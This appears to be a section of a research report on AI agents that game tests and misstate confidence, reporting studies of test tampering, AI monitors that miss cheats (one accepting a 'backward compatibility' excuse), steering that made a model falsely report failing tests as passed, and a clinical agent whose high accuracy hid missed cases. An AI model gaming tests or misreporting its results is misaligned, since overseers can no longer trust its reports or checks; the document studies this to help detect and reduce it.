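Gaming can also make a badly calibrated agent look well calibrated. Imagine an agent that states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks, solves 40, games the tests on 45 and fails 15. It passes 85 tasks, so it seems overconfident by 5 points when the true figure is 50. A calibration reward based on those tests would teach it to state 85%, its pass rate, and the measured overconfidence would then be zero.

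A second model can check for gamed passes, but it will miss some. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the contest tasks but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. One monitor accepted a cheat because the agent had justified it as "backward compatibility". At the software-repair rates, a monitor would remove between 19 and 29 of the 45 gamed passes in the example, and the agent's measured overconfidence would still be too low, at 24 to 34 points.

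These calculations are arguments about what a developer would see. METR measured a real case, in which its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. It is less clear whether a hack also misleads the agent. o3 could identify one of its hacks as contrary to the user's wishes, so a model may recognise that its pass was false.

The closest evidence comes from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues. After Qwen tampered with the tests, its task badness, an internal signal of how badly the task seems to be going, fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8%, near the level on a solvable task. In runs that kept failing honestly, it stayed at 5.6%. But this signal doesn't estimate the chance that the work is right, and Gemma showed no such fall, perhaps because its runs ended soon after the cheat. A direct test would compare how much an agent's stated confidence changes after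 a gamed pass and after an honest one.

The fall in Qwen also means that a hack can hide the pressure that preceded it, because someone who examined only the end of the run would find nothing unusual. The agent's writing may not reveal it either. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic steered a model towards desperation, the model cheated more, and that in some cases its reasoning still looked calm and methodical.

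### A clinical system that hid its failures

A good overall score can hide failure without any cheating. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their system, Pythia, uses a language model to decide whether a doctor's note records a certain symptom. Other agents, running on the same model, examine its mistakes and rewrite its instructions for up to seven rounds. The researchers used 200 notes to develop the instructions and another 200 to test them.

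Brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, appeared in about 3% of notes. In the third and sixth rounds, Pythia found none of the cases in the test notes, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. With 6 cases among 200 notes, a program that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate.

The *F1 score* is more revealing here because it ignores the notes that the system correctly leaves unflagged:

F1 = 2 × cases found / (2 × cases found + false alarms + cases missed)

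The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and a system that finds no cases scores 0. The researchers tried two ways of keeping Pythia from getting worse. A "guiding agent" told the system to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. A "selector agent" let all seven rounds finish, then chose the round with the best F1 score on the development notes. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes.

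| Symptom (share of notes) | First round | Seventh round | With guiding agent | With selector agent | Best round in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

For brain fog, the guiding agent achieved the highest F1 score on the development notes (0.47) but found no cases in the test notes. With so few examples, instructions can fit the particular notes rather than the symptom, and optimising harder for the score selects for these accidental fits, which is another instance of the optimiser's curse. The swings in the unguided system resemble the overshooting safety penalty. The system tightened its criteria to remove false alarms, began to miss cases, and then loosened the criteria too far. It overcorrected without panic,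 since nothing threatened it.

The paper's conclusion that selecting works better than intervening needs some qualification. The guiding agent made the result worse for brain fog, but for the other two symptoms it beat the unguided seventh round. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary, says the guiding agent intensified the swings, but in the paper, it reduced them on the development notes. The selector chose the first round every time, so it did exactly as well as stopping after that round.

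The brain fog results are also fragile because there are only 6 cases, so each one changes the share found by 17 percentage points. Cagan and colleagues describe the deterioration as worse for rarer symptoms, but shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45% of its F1 score, while chest pain lost 17%. The study convincingly shows that accuracy can stay high while a system misses every case it is meant to find.

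### When one remedy undoes another

The clearest conflict appeared when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues increased the dose of their steering. The last column below covers runs without cheating.

| Task badness subtracted | Runs that cheated | Replies to a failed submission that noted the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.25) | 39% | 99% |
| Strong (0.375) | 10% | 54% |
| Strongest (0.5) | 0% | 10% |

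At the strongest dose, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed, even right after a message saying the test had failed. The remedy for cheating under pressure had produced false confidence, which an ordinary check would have missed because the model solved the normal version of the task in all 20 runs and was right to believe that it had passed. Developers who try to make a model calmer should therefore test it on tasks where it has to notice its own failures.

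Pessimism could create a conflict in the other direction, although this is so far only an argument. Suppose the office robot has twelve minutes of charge and estimates that it needs seven to finish the room and dock, with an error of three minutes (one standard deviation). Its real chance of running out is about 5%. If it adds two standard deviations to its estimate, it plans for thirteen minutes and treats the situation as an emergency. If it then simply docks early, the only harm would be an unfinished room. But if the emergency also makes it search less carefully for a route, the cautious estimate has caused the failure that makes it drive off the step.

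The experiments by Yu and colleagues don't settle this, because none of their tasks involved a threat. They do show that too much caution can reduce accuracy even without one. With 512 answers per maths problem, accuracy fell from 81.0% when the penalty had 80% of the weight to 79.8% when it had all the weight.

Feedback involves a similar trade-off. An overconfident agent needs to learn when its work has failed, and in ImpossibleBench, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised honest performance on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%. However, it also raised cheating on the impossible versions by 5 points. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered performance on the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored most of the honest performance, though agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.

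A penalty for admitting failure could encourage both cheating and false confidence. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a detected cheat loses 2, and the developer detects half of all cheats. Cheating on an impossible task then earns −0.5 points on average. That is worse for the agent than reporting failure honestly if the report earns 0, but better if the report loses 1 point.

The effect on stated confidence follows from Damani and colleagues' calibration reward, which averages p² − (q − p)² for an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q. Now subtract c × (1 − q), a charge for every point of admitted doubt. The best confidence to state becomes

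q = p + c/2

up to a limit of 100%. With c at 0.4, an agent with a 40% chance of being right does best by claiming 60%.

Experiments have tested the opposite policy of making it easier to admit failure. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase they could use to end the task immediately and ask for human help. On the conflicting repair tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the effect varied by model. A way out greatly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but made no difference or slightly increased it for the others.

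Neither study varied the penalty for admitting failure, so both support the argument about penalties only indirectly. An option to admit failure that is too attractive might also teach an agent to abandon difficult tasks it could have solved. Developers can check for this by offering the same option on solvable tasks and counting how often the agent takes it.
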